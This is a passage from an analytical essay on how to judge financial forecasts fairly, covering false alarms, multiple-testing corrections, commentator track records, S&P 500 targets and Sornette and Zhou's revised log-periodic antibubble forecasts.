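Judging crash warnings also requires counting false alarms. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, describe an imaginary model that predicted the start of the last three large floods to within a day. An agency pays for it and prepares for the next flood, which never comes. Counting false alarms, the model had predicted "10 of the last 3" floods. The phrase adapts the economist Paul Samuelson's joke that Wall Street had predicted nine of the last five recessions. They recommend scoring forecasts on a regular schedule, such as weekly, and not only in the weeks before known floods. They also want forecasters to archive or register their forecasts, which serves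 the same purpose as the Financial Bubble Experiment's promise to reveal every case.

People who judge a forecast can also make attempts that they don't report. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested forecasting methods on sales data from an online marketplace. The company's own method came second of 19 when they scored forecasts of total sales, but 23rd of 25 when they scored each of 1,887 customers separately. An evaluator who tries both kinds of scoring and reports only one has made two attempts. The amplitude test for the Nikkei already allowed six attempts, because it had three base dates and two end dates to choose from.

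### Track records that count everything

An outsider can avoid selective reporting by collecting all of a forecaster's public predictions. *Guru Grades* (2026), from the investment research site CXO Advisory, does this for 42 commentators on American shares. By 2 December 2026 the site had counted 1,222 of their predictions since 2022, and 42% were right. Predicting a rise on each of the same dates would have been right 62% of the time under the same rules.

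Of the 21 commentators with enough predictions to grade, only Ed Yardeni clearly beat that benchmark, with 36 correct predictions out of 51, or 71%. Even his result may be luck, because a forecaster with a 62% chance of being right each time would do at least as well about 13% of the time. Among 21 such forecasters, at least one would do so about 95% of the time.

The rising market favored the benchmark, and bearish predictions were right only 23% of the time. The ranking therefore partly measures how optimistic the forecasters were. Jeremy Grantham, who made no bullish predictions, was right 19% of the time.

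Optimism does not explain every score. *The Wall Street strategist who nailed 2023's stock rally* (Ma, 2024) reported that Tom Lee of the research firm Fundstrat made the most accurate forecast for 2023 in a Bloomberg survey. CXO Advisory classed 93% of Lee's predictions as bullish, but only 32 of 74 (43%) were right. Both results can be true, because the first concerns a single year-end target and the second covers dozens of predictions over various periods. But a reader who knew only about 2023 would greatly overrate Lee's record.

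CXO Advisory's earlier study covers 6,582 forecasts made by 68 commentators from the end of 1998 to 2012, and 46.9% of the forecasts were right. The site looked for dated archives that nobody appeared to have filtered afterwards. It excluded forecasts that were too vague to grade or that were conditional on other data. If a forecast had no date, the site set the horizon by how often the commentator published, so it judged a weekly columnist's forecasts after a week.

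A bullish forecast also had to beat the market's usual return, which CXO Advisory put at 4% for six months and 8% for a year. If someone recommended shares for the next six months and the index rose 1%, the forecast counted as wrong. When one part of a forecast came true and another did not, the forecast counted once as right and once as wrong.

People can still disagree about a grade under these rules. In a dispute over a comment from May 2009, CXO Advisory kept its grade but wrote that a more precise comment, such as a plan to buy again after any fall of at least 2%, would have been convincing.

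With the hurdle for bullish forecasts, guessing should be right roughly half the time. If the 6,582 forecasts were independent, 46.9% would be five standard errors below 50%. But they all concern the same market, and many overlap in time, so the safest conclusion is that the group did no better than chance. The share of correct forecasts was 57% after the first 44 and later settled near 47%. CXO Advisory suggests that many commentators had a lucky start, which attracted media attention or gave them the confidence to publish. Later success was also hard to maintain. For example, Louis Navellier ranked eighth of 68 in the old study, with 60% right, but has scored 46% since 2022.

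Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, reanalysed these forecasts because they thought some deserved more credit than others. They kept CXO Advisory's verdicts but weighted each forecast by its horizon, from 0.25 for up to a month to 1 for more than nine months. They then multiplied this weight by 1 if the forecast was specific or 0.5 if it was vague. They considered "The market will be volatile in the next few days" vague because an investor could not act on it alone. A forecaster's accuracy is the total weight of their correct forecasts divided by the total weight of all their forecasts.

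A computer program assigned the weights by looking for keywords such as "soon", and gave the lowest weight to forecasts that had none. Bailey and colleagues tuned the keywords on 14 commentators whose forecasts they had also weighted by hand, and the program's accuracy scores differed from their own by about 8% on average. They gave no such figure for the other 54 commentators. They found that 48% of all forecasts were correct, counting neutral ones as correct, and that most commentators did not do significantly better than chance.

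The weights encourage forecasters to be specific, but they can also let one lucky forecast dominate a record. Suppose someone gets one specific forecast for the coming year right and three vague forecasts for the coming week wrong. The specific forecast has a weight of 1 and each vague one has a weight of 0.125, so the weighted accuracy is 73%, though only one forecast in four was right.

The new weights moved John Buckingham from eleventh place to first, with an accuracy of 79% based on only 17 forecasts. CXO Advisory counted ten of them as right, and coin flips would get at least that many right 31% of the time. LeCompte reports in *Guru Re-grades* that the new weights moved commentators by 4.6 places on average.

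### The S&P 500 targets for 2025

Every December, banks and research firms publish year-end targets for the S&P 500 for the following year. The index began 2025 at 5,882 and ended it at 6,845, according to IFA, an investment adviser. Avantis Investors' *2025 Market Forecasters' Report Card* (2025) lists targets from 20 firms, ranging from 4,450 to 7,100. The median was 6,600, which was 3.6% too low. A forecast of no change would have been 14% too low, so the typical strategist did well that year. But 2025 was the only year since 2018 in which the median forecast came within ten percentage points of the actual return. Avantis sells funds and advises investors not to trade on forecasts, so it has an interest in pointing this out.

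The next table shows nine firms' original targets and their targets in mid-April 2025, after new American tariffs had caused share prices to fall sharply. The April figures come from *‘So wrong’ stock forecasters struggle to see through trade chaos* (Menton, 2025) and ThinkAdvisor (2025).

| Firm | Original target | Error | April target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | 7,100 | +3.7% | 5,950 | −13.1% |
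| Wells Fargo | 7,007 | +2.4% | 7,007 | +2.4% |
| Deutsche Bank | 7,000 | +2.3% | 7,000 | +2.3% |
| Evercore ISI | 6,800 | −0.7% | 5,600 | −18.2% |
| Societe Generale | 6,750 | −1.4% | 6,400 | −6.5% |
| Bank of America | 6,666 | −2.6% | 5,600 | −18.2% |
| Citigroup | 6,500 | −5.0% | 5,800 | −15.3% |
| JPMorgan | 6,500 | −5.0% | 5,200 | −24.0% |
| BCA Research | 4,450 | −35.0% | 4,450 | −35.0% |

Evercore's original target looks very good on its own, but the firm cut it in April. Fortune (2025) reported that by September the target was 6,250, with the index just under 6,700. The firm therefore had at least three targets for the same date, and it had already replaced the good one. At least 15 of the 20 firms on Avantis's list cut their targets in April, so by then the group had made at least 35 forecasts.

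It is not surprising that the best original target was accurate, because the targets were close together. Between 6,300 and 7,100, there was no gap of more than 200 points between neighboring published targets. Wherever the index had ended in that range, at least one firm would have been within 100 points, or about 1.5%.

The choice of list also affects which forecaster ranks first. investingLive (2025) praised Societe Generale's "remarkable precision" shortly before the end of the year, but its ranking left out Evercore, whose original target was closer. Lists can also leave out the worst forecasts. Fortune (2024) reported that none of the 19 strategists Bloomberg tracked expected a fall in 2025. Kiplinger's *What's in Store for the Bull Market in 2025?* (2024) included the bank Stifel's target of 5,500, which implied a fall of 8%, but left out BCA's 4,450.

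The London Bullion Market Association (LBMA) avoids this problem in its yearly contest by fixing the list of forecasters and the rule for winning in advance. By 13 January, 30 analysts had predicted the year's average gold price for LBMA's *2025 Precious Metals Forecast Survey* (2025). Their forecasts ran from $2,500 to $2,925 an ounce. The actual average was $3,431.54 (LBMA, 2026), so the highest forecast won despite being 15% too low. No analyst had expected gold to trade above $3,290 during the year. The highest forecasts for silver, platinum and palladium also won, and they were also below the actual averages.

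The closest forecast looks precise when the outcome falls within the range of forecasts. If the outcome falls outside that range, the closest is simply the highest or lowest forecast. The S&P 500 targets for the end of 2026 will soon provide another example. They ranged from 7,000 to 8,100, the tightest cluster in almost a decade, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bullish Equity Analyst Consensus Is a Worry for Some Investors* (2025).

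### Correcting for many attempts

A judge who knows about all the attempts can correct for them. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false success by the number of attempts. To keep that chance at or below 5% for 14 forecasts, a judge should accept a hit only if the probability of getting it by luck was 0.36% or less. The correction is too strict when the attempts resemble one another, as 14 versions of one formula usually do.

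In 2000 the econometrician Halbert White published the reality check, a test that takes these resemblances into account. It compares the best result from many models with the best result that the same number of useless models would produce. *Technical Trading* (2014), a set of lecture slides, applies the test to trading rules, which a computer can generate by the thousand.

1. For each model and each period, subtract the model's error from the benchmark's. Average the differences for each model and note the largest average.
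2. Create an artificial history by drawing blocks of periods at random from the real one, with repetition. Use the same periods for every model, so that models which tend to succeed together still do.
3. Calculate each model's average in the artificial history and subtract its real average. This removes any true advantage and leaves only luck. Note the largest result.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which luck alone produced a larger figure than the best model's real average.

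Suppose the judge measures each model's advantage in standard errors. A single useless model has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.645, but the best of 14 independent useless models has a 51% chance. To keep the chance at 5% for 14 models, the threshold should be 2.68.

Adding very poor models to White's test can make a good model fail, because the test calculates the role of luck as if every model were as good as the benchmark. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, published in 2005, reduces this problem. It divides each model's average by its standard error, so that one erratic model can't dominate, and it largely stops models that did much worse than the benchmark from raising the threshold. Chu (2023), in *Technical analysis with machine learning classification algorithms*, extended White's reality check to machine-learning models that predict the direction of a share index.

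Both tests need the results of every model, including the ones the researcher discarded. Suppose someone tries 1,000 useless, independent models and shows the judge only the best 14. The judge will use a threshold of 2.68 instead of the correct one, about 3.9. The best of the 1,000 exceeds 2.68 about 97% of the time, so the correction gives almost no protection. Like the tests that compare paths, these two don't work for a single curve such as the Nikkei forecast.

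When the number of attempts is unknown, a judge can calculate how many would make the hit unremarkable and ask whether that many were plausibly made. For the Nikkei forecast, eight independent attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one such hit by chance. The publicly known log-periodic forecasts from before 1999 include the bond forecast and the October 1997 bet, but a search for others would have to cover all the markets the physicists had studied.

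The count also depends on how the judge found the forecast. A judge who read the preprint in January 1999 and decided then to follow it needs to count only the physicists' own attempts. If the judge first heard of it in 2000, because it had come true, the count should also include other people's forecasts of the Nikkei for 1999. Banks and brokers publish such forecasts every year, and if there were enough of them, one was likely to come this close.

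## Judging revised forecasts and explanations given afterwards

When a forecast starts to miss, the forecaster can refit the model by estimating its parameters again with the latest prices, or keep the curve and explain the miss. Either response can be reasonable, but a forecaster who uses both can be wrong for years without admitting a failure. Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou did both with their 2002 forecast of the S&P 500, but they did so in public and kept most of the record open, so readers can still check what they changed and when.

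### Three years of S&P 500 forecasts

In *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent* (2002), Sornette and Zhou compared the falling American market with the Nikkei of eleven years earlier. They called both declines "antibubbles", meaning that shared pessimism drives prices down much as shared optimism drives them up in a bubble. They fitted the log-periodic formula to two years of prices ending on 24 August 2002, when the index stood at 941, and forecast a rise until about the first quarter of 2003, then a severe fall ending in the first half of 2004. They showed the predicted levels, a high of about 1,000 and a low below 700, only on the charts, and did not say what result would count as a success.

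From October 2002, Zhou and Sornette posted updates almost every month. In January 2003, their paper *Renormalization group analysis of the 2000-2002 anti-bubble* added a formula that combined six waves and could reproduce five sharp falls since 2000. They now expected the index to be at about 1,000 in the first quarter of 2003 and 650 in early or mid-2004. Instead, it fell to 801 on 11 March 2003.

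Sornette and Zhou thought uncertainty about the coming war in Iraq had probably caused this drop. They asked readers to judge the forecast over the whole period from August 2002 to summer 2004, and added, "We stand by our prediction". This commitment was useful because it fixed a date for judging the forecast more than a year ahead.

The index then rose, but the forecasts stayed low. LeCompte, who followed the updates, reports that the refits of early 2003 lowered the predicted minimum to just under 600, and that it was only a little over 600 that autumn. In August 2003, with the index near 1,000, Sornette and Zhou (2003), in *Prediction*, still expected a drastic turn downwards until the summer of 2004. The sharp points in the January formula had coincided with crashes in every fit up to May, but from June they coincided with rallies. Sornette and Zhou added a variant that could reproduce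 both, and wrote that the change did not fundamentally affect their prediction.

They also designed a test of whether the antibubble had ended, described in *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"*. They simulated many possible continuations of the price series over six months. In some, the price kept following the curve with added noise, and in others it became a random walk. They refitted the formula to each one and recorded how far the parameters moved. When they did the same with actual prices up to February 2004, the parameters moved much further than they would have if the pattern had continued, so they concluded that the antibubble had ended in the United States. They had published the test in 2003, before they knew the result, and they reported the result although it went against them, which few forecasters do.

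However, they limited this conclusion to prices in dollars. In the February 2004 update, Sornette and Zhou suggested that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had distorted the pattern, which might still be present underneath. They therefore looked at the index as a foreigner would, in euros, pounds and gold. In the March update, they called the rise since May 2003 unsustainable and expected a crash or, more probably, a downward path "if the dollar stabilizes". The dollar changed little against the euro over the next six months, and the S&P 500 rose from 1,104 to 1,120.

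The August 2004 update contained fitted curves for ten series, including three European share indices and a broader American one. It omitted the S&P 500 in dollars, the subject of the original forecast. The update described the antibubble as "right on track" in Europe. The German index, the DAX, gained more than 40% by the end of 2005.

In December 2004, Zhou and Sornette stopped updating their projections for the American market and conceded that the projections had not been verified. In *Fundamental Factors versus Herding in the 2000-2005 US Stock Market and Prediction*, they recall the reasons they gave: they had modelled only herding and left out the economy, the Federal Reserve, foreign investors and the dollar. They called this approach too simplistic and said their live experiment had shown its limits.

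They then tested models that combined herding with interest rates, volatility and exchange rates. To their surprise, they preferred a version of the log-periodic formula with none of these factors. So a few months after blaming the failure on missing factors, they made a new forecast that left those factors out. According to LeCompte, the new forecast for the index was about 1,080 at the end of 2005 and 980 at the end of 2006. The index was actually at 1,248 and 1,418 on those dates.

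One model with all the factors had fitted past prices slightly better than the one the researchers chose. They rejected it partly because large contributions from different factors cancelled each other out, which is a common sign of overfitting. They also objected that its herding component rose over time, unlike in their earlier fits. This objection is weaker because it assumes the earlier fits were right about herding, even though the forecasts based on them had just failed.

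### How good were the explanations?

The war in Iraq was given as the reason the index was below the forecast in March 2003, and Federal Reserve policy as the reason it was above the forecast a year later. Both probably did affect share prices. But a forecaster who can cite bad news after a fall and loose monetary policy after a rise can explain any outcome.

The timing of the interest-rate cuts also counts against the second explanation. The Federal Reserve had lowered its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% in 2001, before Sornette and Zhou made their forecast. It cut the rate by only another 0.75 points afterwards, in November 2002 and June 2003. Most of the cuts were therefore already known, and the herding curve had fitted prices well while they took place. Cuts can take a long time to affect the economy, so this does not refute the explanation. But the 2005 paper still describes the fall in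 interest rates as a consequence of the falling stock market, and it is hard to see how the fall in rates could also be an outside disturbance.

The authors maintained that their projections had been good from a foreigner's point of view. The euro rose from about $0.97 in August 2002 to about $1.22 in mid-2004, so the S&P 500 lost about 3% in euros over that period, but the original forecast was for a fall of more than a quarter. The weak dollar explains why a European investor missed most of the American recovery, but not why the predicted crash didn't happen.

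Using different currencies also allowed extra attempts. Zhou and Sornette fitted the index in eight units and found the results for the pound and the euro much more convincing than the rest. The typical gap between the curve and the price was 3.7% in pounds, 4.3% in dollars, 4.5% in euros and 5.0% in gold. Only the curve in pounds fitted more closely than the one in dollars, although they concluded that the antibubble was still under way in pounds, euros and gold.

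### Johansen's objection

News reports cited the Nikkei work in support of the S&P 500 forecast. Johansen, Sornette's co-author on the Nikkei forecast, soon called this inappropriate in *Comment on recent claims by Sornette and Zhou* (2003). The Nikkei forecast was based on nine years of prices, while the S&P 500 forecast was based on two. The frequency of the waves also differed by a factor of two.

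Johansen mainly objected that the new work had dropped restrictions that limited what the method could fit. In more than 30 earlier cases, mostly bubbles that ended in crashes, the exponent α had been about 0.33 ± 0.18 and the frequency ω about 6.36 ± 1.56. Sornette and Zhou now accepted exponents of 1 or more, as well as a positive value of B, which turns the long decline into a long rise. They had found six such "bullish antibubbles", in countries such as Australia and Mexico. A formula that can describe both falling and rising markets rules out much less than one that describes only falling markets, even with the same number of parameters.

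Sornette and Zhou replied that the limit on the exponent had never been much use for detecting bubbles, and that it was better to "let the data speak". They explained the different frequency by adding a second wave that oscillates twice as fast. Either wave can dominate, so a frequency near 12 can belong to the same family as one near 6. There is some theory behind this, but it makes the method more permissive. Johansen's range for ω runs from 4.8 to 7.9. Accepting twice those values as well adds the range from 9.6 to 15.8, which triples the total width. The S&P 500 fits had a frequency of about 11.4, which is only in the second range.

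Johansen also complained about the starting date, and here Sornette and Zhou had a better answer. Johansen and Sornette had started the Nikkei curve at the market's peak, while Sornette and Zhou let the fitting procedure choose the date. Johansen objected that this removed yet another restriction on the fit. Sornette and Zhou argued that it removed an arbitrary choice by the analyst. They were right, because a market can have several plausible peaks, but the date then has to count as a fitted parameter.

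Their reply claimed that the Nikkei and the American market did not differ, either qualitatively or quantitatively. In 2005 they withdrew the quantitative claim because the two antibubbles had developed very differently. Johansen had been right that the success in Japan was weak support for the American forecast.

### How to score the revisions

Every version of a forecast needs its own score, measured from the last data point its authors used. A refit from November 2003 gets no credit for matching prices up to that month, and its benchmark is that month's price, not the price at the time of the first forecast.

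The table applies this rule to four versions of the S&P 500 forecast. It compares each predicted low with the lowest close of 2004, 1,063 on 12 August. This favours the forecasters, because the index closed higher on every other day of the year. The last two columns show how far 1,063 was above the predicted low and above the index level when the forecast was made, which is the no-change forecast.

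| Version | Index at the time | Predicted low | Above the prediction | Above no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | 941 | Under 700 | Over 52% | 13% |
| January 2003 | 910 | 650 | 64% | 17% |
| May 2003 | 944 | Just under 600 | About 77% | 13% |
| November 2003 | 1,050 | A little over 600 | About 70% | 1% |

All three revisions were less accurate than the original, although they used more data. The no-change forecast was far better each time. A no-change forecast was also more accurate than the 2005 forecast. At the end of 2005, the index was 16% above the prediction but 5% above its March 2005 level. At the end of 2006, it was 45% above the prediction and 20% above the March 2005 level.

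The first version of a forecast has to be scored at its horizon, even if the forecaster has withdrawn it. Otherwise anyone could avoid a bad score by revising the forecast the day before the outcome. A withdrawal is still useful to readers, who should act on the latest version, so a judge can also score the whole series, using whichever version was current on each date. But the versions share most of their data and are not independent trials, so four misses for the same year count for little more than one.

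A chart should show the original and refitted curves separately and mark where the data for each one ended. Sornette and Zhou did this well in their August 2003 update, which showed the August 2002 curves in red and the new ones in black, so the differences were easy to see. They also showed bundles of ten curves, made by adding random noise to the fitted curve and fitting the formula again. The curves in each bundle stayed close together, which they took as a sign of robustness. But all ten were fitted to simulated prices generated from the formula itself. A bundle therefore shows how uncertain the forecast is if the formula is right, but it doesn't test the formula, which was the main source of uncertainty.

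A judge should also count the parameters a revision adds and the restrictions it drops, including those in any comparison with other data. Sornette and Zhou first shifted the Nikkei by eleven years to line it up with the S&P 500. In August 2003 they replaced this with a shift and a change of speed, which they chose by searching for the highest correlations between five-year stretches of the two indices. Such a search would often find an impressive match between two unrelated random walks too.

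Statistical tests can show whether an extra parameter is worth having, but they are easy to misuse with prices. Zhou and Sornette compared their simple formula with one that has two more parameters. On three years of daily prices, the standard test gave a probability of about 8 in a trillion that the improvement was due to chance, but with weekly prices the probability was 1.3%. When they used artificial price series, made by shuffling the simple formula's errors in month-long blocks, the probability rose to 11%.

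The answers differ so much because the standard test treats each day's error as new information. If a price is above the curve on Monday, it will almost certainly be above it on Tuesday, so 750 daily errors contain far less information than 750 independent ones. The authors saw the problem and called using such tests on price series "very dangerous", but in their 2005 paper they used the same standard test to support the longer formula.

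These rules also apply to the refits of the 2011 food-price model. They don't help when the forecaster has never defined success, as in the Financial Bubble Experiment.

### What the revisions of a sound forecast look like

Revising a forecast is not a bad sign in itself, because a forecaster who ignores new prices wastes information. The economist William Nordhaus explained in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) that if someone forecasts the same event repeatedly and uses all the available information each time, nobody can predict the next revision from the earlier ones.

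Suppose a forecaster updates a prediction of December's wheat price every month, and each revision is usually followed by another half as large in the same direction. In March the forecaster raises the prediction by $8. Readers can then expect further increases in the prediction of $4, $2, $1 and so on, about $8 in all, so the forecaster should have raised it by $16 in March. Nordhaus found that actual forecasters often adjust their forecasts too slowly in response to news.

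The opposite mistake is to overreact, so that later revisions tend to undo earlier ones. Readers can detect this by comparing the size of the revisions with the errors in the first forecasts. If revisions are unpredictable, their variances add up, so typical monthly revisions of 0.06 in log terms over a year imply a typical error of about 0.21 in the first forecast. If the first forecasts are usually wrong by only 0.10, most of the revisions are noise and readers would do better to ignore them.

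Both checks need many forecasts. Several banks cut their S&P 500 targets in April 2025 and would have been more accurate if they hadn't, but this is only one episode. The index had just fallen sharply, and someone who believes prices follow a random walk would lower a target by about as much as the price fell.

In the S&P 500 updates of 2002 and 2003, the predicted low for 2004 went down even though the index rose by 12% between August 2002 and November 2003. The further fall needed to reach that low grew from about a quarter to about 40%. The forecast became bolder as the evidence against it grew, although that evidence should have made its authors less confident. Someone who believes that prices must return to a curve can still defend the change.

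### Does it matter which came first?

A refitted curve is designed to match known prices, so each new version looks good when it is published. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known data accommodation, and they disagree about whether it is weaker evidence than successful prediction.

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained why a successful prediction is often better evidence for a formula than accommodation, which means fitting the formula to data already known. Data contain a pattern and noise. A researcher who has all the data can choose a formula flexible enough to fit both, and fitting the noise (overfitting) will make later forecasts worse. Someone who makes a prediction can't fit the noise in data that don't exist yet, so a successful prediction is evidence that the formula has captured some of the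 pattern. On this account, prediction has no other special value, and accommodation may be just as good if researchers can show that they guarded against overfitting in some other way.

Zhou and Sornette tried to guard against it in January 2003. To decide how many waves to include, they removed up to five consecutive prices, fitted the formula to the rest, and checked how well it recovered the missing ones. Six waves did best. But the fit still used the prices on either side of each gap, so this tested whether the formula could fill in a missing week, which is much easier than extending it by a year or more.

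They also tested the formula by forecasting from successive dates in 2001 and 2002 as if later prices were unknown. Over 20 to 70 days, it got the direction right about 75% of the time. They regarded this as genuine predictive power, but they had chosen the formula because it reproduced the crashes of those same years. They wrote that only forward predictions could be the ultimate proof, and the forward prediction of 650 missed badly.

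John Maynard Keynes took the opposing view. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". On this view, support is a relation between a theory and the evidence, so it can't depend on when somebody thought of the theory. For example, the orbit of Mercury shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it in 1915. Most physicists consider this match excellent evidence for general relativity, and they are right, because the theory had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to get 43.

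The date of a forecast is the best protection outsiders have against overfitting. The log-periodic formula, unlike Einstein's theory, is easy to adjust, and outsiders rarely know how many versions the researchers tried. If they did, they could judge the risk of overfitting directly and ignore the date. Keynes was probably right that the date doesn't matter in principle, but this is little help to someone who fits curves to prices.

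Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, focused on what happens after a theory fails. Scientists nearly always change something and carry on, and Lakatos did not object to that. He called a change progressive if it makes new predictions and at least some of them come true, and ad hoc if it only removes the problem.

Two proposals by the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier show why the new prediction matters. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, he kept Newton's theory and proposed an unknown planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the position he predicted. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but astronomers searched for decades and found nothing. Both proposals were legitimate when he made them, because a telescope could have shown either to be wrong.

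A revised price forecast is legitimate on the same condition. It needs a new curve with dates and a pass mark, and it has to differ enough from a no-change forecast that later prices can count against it. By this standard, the switch to foreign currencies was partly legitimate. In March 2004 Sornette and Zhou predicted a downward path for the S&P 500 in euros, pounds and gold. Later prices could test that prediction, and it failed, since the index in euros was almost unchanged at the end of 2004 and about a sixth higher a year later. The suggestion that the pattern was still there but hidden in dollars did not meet the standard, because no dollar price could have counted against it.

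### Hindsight

Explanations after the event also seem better than they are because people find it hard to remember how uncertain things were. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in experiments published in 1975. People read a description of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different outcome was the true one, and did not tell a fifth group how the war ended. He asked all five groups how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

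People who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%, so the effect did not depend on the outcome being true. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

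Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found the same effect in people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened, and lower probabilities to events they thought had not.

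Forecasters' accounts of their past views need checking even when they are sincere. In August 2003 Sornette and Zhou wrote that they had seen a clear difference between the Nikkei and the S&P 500 as early as September 2002. Yet in their reply to Johansen, written only a few months before that claim, they had found no difference. Hindsight can also mislead the people judging a forecast. In 2004 it was easy to see that low interest rates would lift share prices, but rates had already been low for most of 2002, when prices were falling.

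### Nearly right, or merely early

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He went back to experts once the outcomes were known and asked about their reasoning. In a 1999 study, experts who had been at least 80% confident were right only 45% of the time. Those who were wrong seldom concluded that their theory was at fault. They said that an outside shock had intervened, that the outcome they predicted had almost happened, or that it would still happen and only their timing was wrong. Experts who had been right rarely said that they had almost been wrong.

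Such defences are sometimes true, so a judge can't simply dismiss them, but can apply them equally to successes and failures. If the Federal Reserve's low interest rates excuse the failure of the S&P 500 forecast, then the Bank of Japan's low rates deserve some of the credit for the success of the Nikkei forecast. The Bank of Japan cut its short-term rate almost to zero in February 1999, less than three weeks after Johansen and Sornette published the Nikkei forecast, and the index rose strongly that spring.

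*Dow 36,000*, a book by James Glassman and Kevin Hassett, is a good test of the claim that a forecast was merely early. They published it in the autumn of 1999, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies was at about 10,300. They argued that shares were hardly riskier than bonds in the long run and that investors would soon realise this. They expected the rise to 36,000 to take perhaps three to five years. Five years later, the Dow was at about 10,100. Glassman conceded in 2011 that the forecast had been wrong.

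The Dow first closed above 36,000 on 2 November 2021, which was 22 years after the book came out. Reaching that level in five years would have required growth of 28% a year, but reaching it in 22 years required only 5.8%. Many people who thought the book absurd would have expected shares to grow at about that rate, so the fact that the Dow eventually reached 36,000 doesn't support the argument that shares were worth more than three times their price in 1999.

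The S&P 500 forecast came true in the same sense. The index closed below 700 in March 2009, during the financial crisis, nearly five years after the date Sornette and Zhou had given. If the index had followed a random walk with no drift and 20% volatility from August 2002, it would have had about a 14% chance of being below 700 in mid-2004, and about a 55% chance of closing below 700 at least once by March 2009.

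## How much one successful forecast says about a model

Johansen and Sornette wrote in February 2000 that a single successful forecast "bears essentially no weight" by the usual standards of statistics, but they thought those standards were wrong for a forecast like theirs. Nobody can rerun 1999 a hundred times and count how often the Nikkei recovers, so they used Bayes' theorem, which shows how much a piece of evidence should change a reader's confidence in a hypothesis.

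### The argument from Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a model is right after its forecast has come true. The calculation uses three numbers: the chance of doing as well by luck (about 9% for the Nikkei forecast), the probability of the outcome if the model is right, and the reader's confidence in the model before seeing the result, called the prior.

The calculation is easiest with odds. A prior of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The Bayes factor is the probability of the outcome if the model is right, divided by the probability of the same outcome if a rival model is right. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds.

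Johansen and Sornette used the Nikkei's change from falling to rising as the outcome. They put its probability at 95% if their model was right and 5% if it was wrong, so the Bayes factor is 19. A neutral reader, who starts with a 50% probability that the model is right, ends with odds of 19 to 1, or 95%. Johansen and Sornette concluded that this one case was enough to convince such a reader. A reader who starts at 10% ends at 68%, and one who starts at 1% ends at 16%.

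They also wrote that a very sceptical reader's belief grows 19-fold. That is correct but sounds more impressive than it is, because a reader who gave the model one chance in a million would now give it 19 in a million. They made clear that the calculation covers only the reversal, not the match between their curve and ten years of prices.

The method is sound, and anyone who accepts the inputs has to accept the 95%.

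### Checking the inputs

The 5% represents what Johansen and Sornette called the "general atmosphere of disbelief" about a Japanese recovery, for which their evidence was economists' pessimism about growth. But the formula uses the probability that share prices would rise if the log-periodic model were false, which depends on how the market behaves rather than on how pessimistic economists are. A random walk with no drift rises in half of all years. Even in the bad period from 1990 to 1998, the Nikkei rose in three of the nine years.

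If the alternative gave the rise a 50% chance instead of 5%, the Bayes factor falls from 19 to 1.9. A reader who started at 50% confidence in the model then reaches only 66%, and one who started at 1% reaches 1.9%. Even a model that was certain of the rise would get a factor of only 2 against a coin toss, so no forecast of direction alone can do much better.

A probability between 5% and 50% is defensible, because the forecast was for a rise after a fall. The index fell in five of the years from 1990 to 1997, and only one of those falls, in 1992, was followed by a rising year. A probability of one in five gives a factor of 4.75, which raises a neutral reader's confidence in the model from 50% to 83%. Five cases are a weak basis for a probability, but this factor is about the highest that the past data support for Johansen and Sornette, and it is far below 19.

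The 95% is also a convention. They called it "the classical confidence level", borrowed from significance testing, and their formula does not itself produce a probability. This input matters less, since lowering it to 70% while keeping the 5% still gives a factor of 14.

Johansen and Sornette also define their two hypotheses inconsistently, first as their prediction of a reversal being correct or wrong, then as believing or disbelieving the model. If "correct" only means that the reversal happened, that hypothesis has a probability of 100% and there is nothing left to infer. The calculation applies to the model only under the second definition.

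A successful forecast of a level can be stronger evidence for a model than a successful forecast of a direction. A random walk from the publication date had a 5.5% chance of ending within 5% of 20,500. If the model gave that band a probability of 55%, a hit has a Bayes factor of 10. At 95%, the factor is 17. The table compares these cases with the authors' own and adds the range of 16,800 to 25,000, which appears to be what they mean by "error-bars of the fit".

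| Outcome | Probability if the model is right | If it is wrong | Bayes factor | From 50% | From 10% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, authors' inputs | 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% | 68% | 16% |
| Any rise | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% | 17% | 1.9% |
| 16,800 to 25,000 | 95% | 24% | 4.0 | 80% | 31% | 3.8% |
| Within 5% of 20,500 | 55% | 5.5% | 10 | 91% | 53% | 9% |
| Within 5% of 20,500, more confident | 95% | 5.5% | 17 | 95% | 66% | 15% |

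The last two rows apply only if the forecasters committed to the 5% band beforehand, and they didn't. If they had, the result would have depended on the day used to check it, because the Nikkei was inside the band on 3 February 2000 but outside it on 25 January, the anniversary of publication. For a model that gave the band a 95% probability, the anniversary close would be a miss. It would multiply the odds in the model's favor by about 1/19, lowering a neutral reader's confidence in the model from 50% to 5%.

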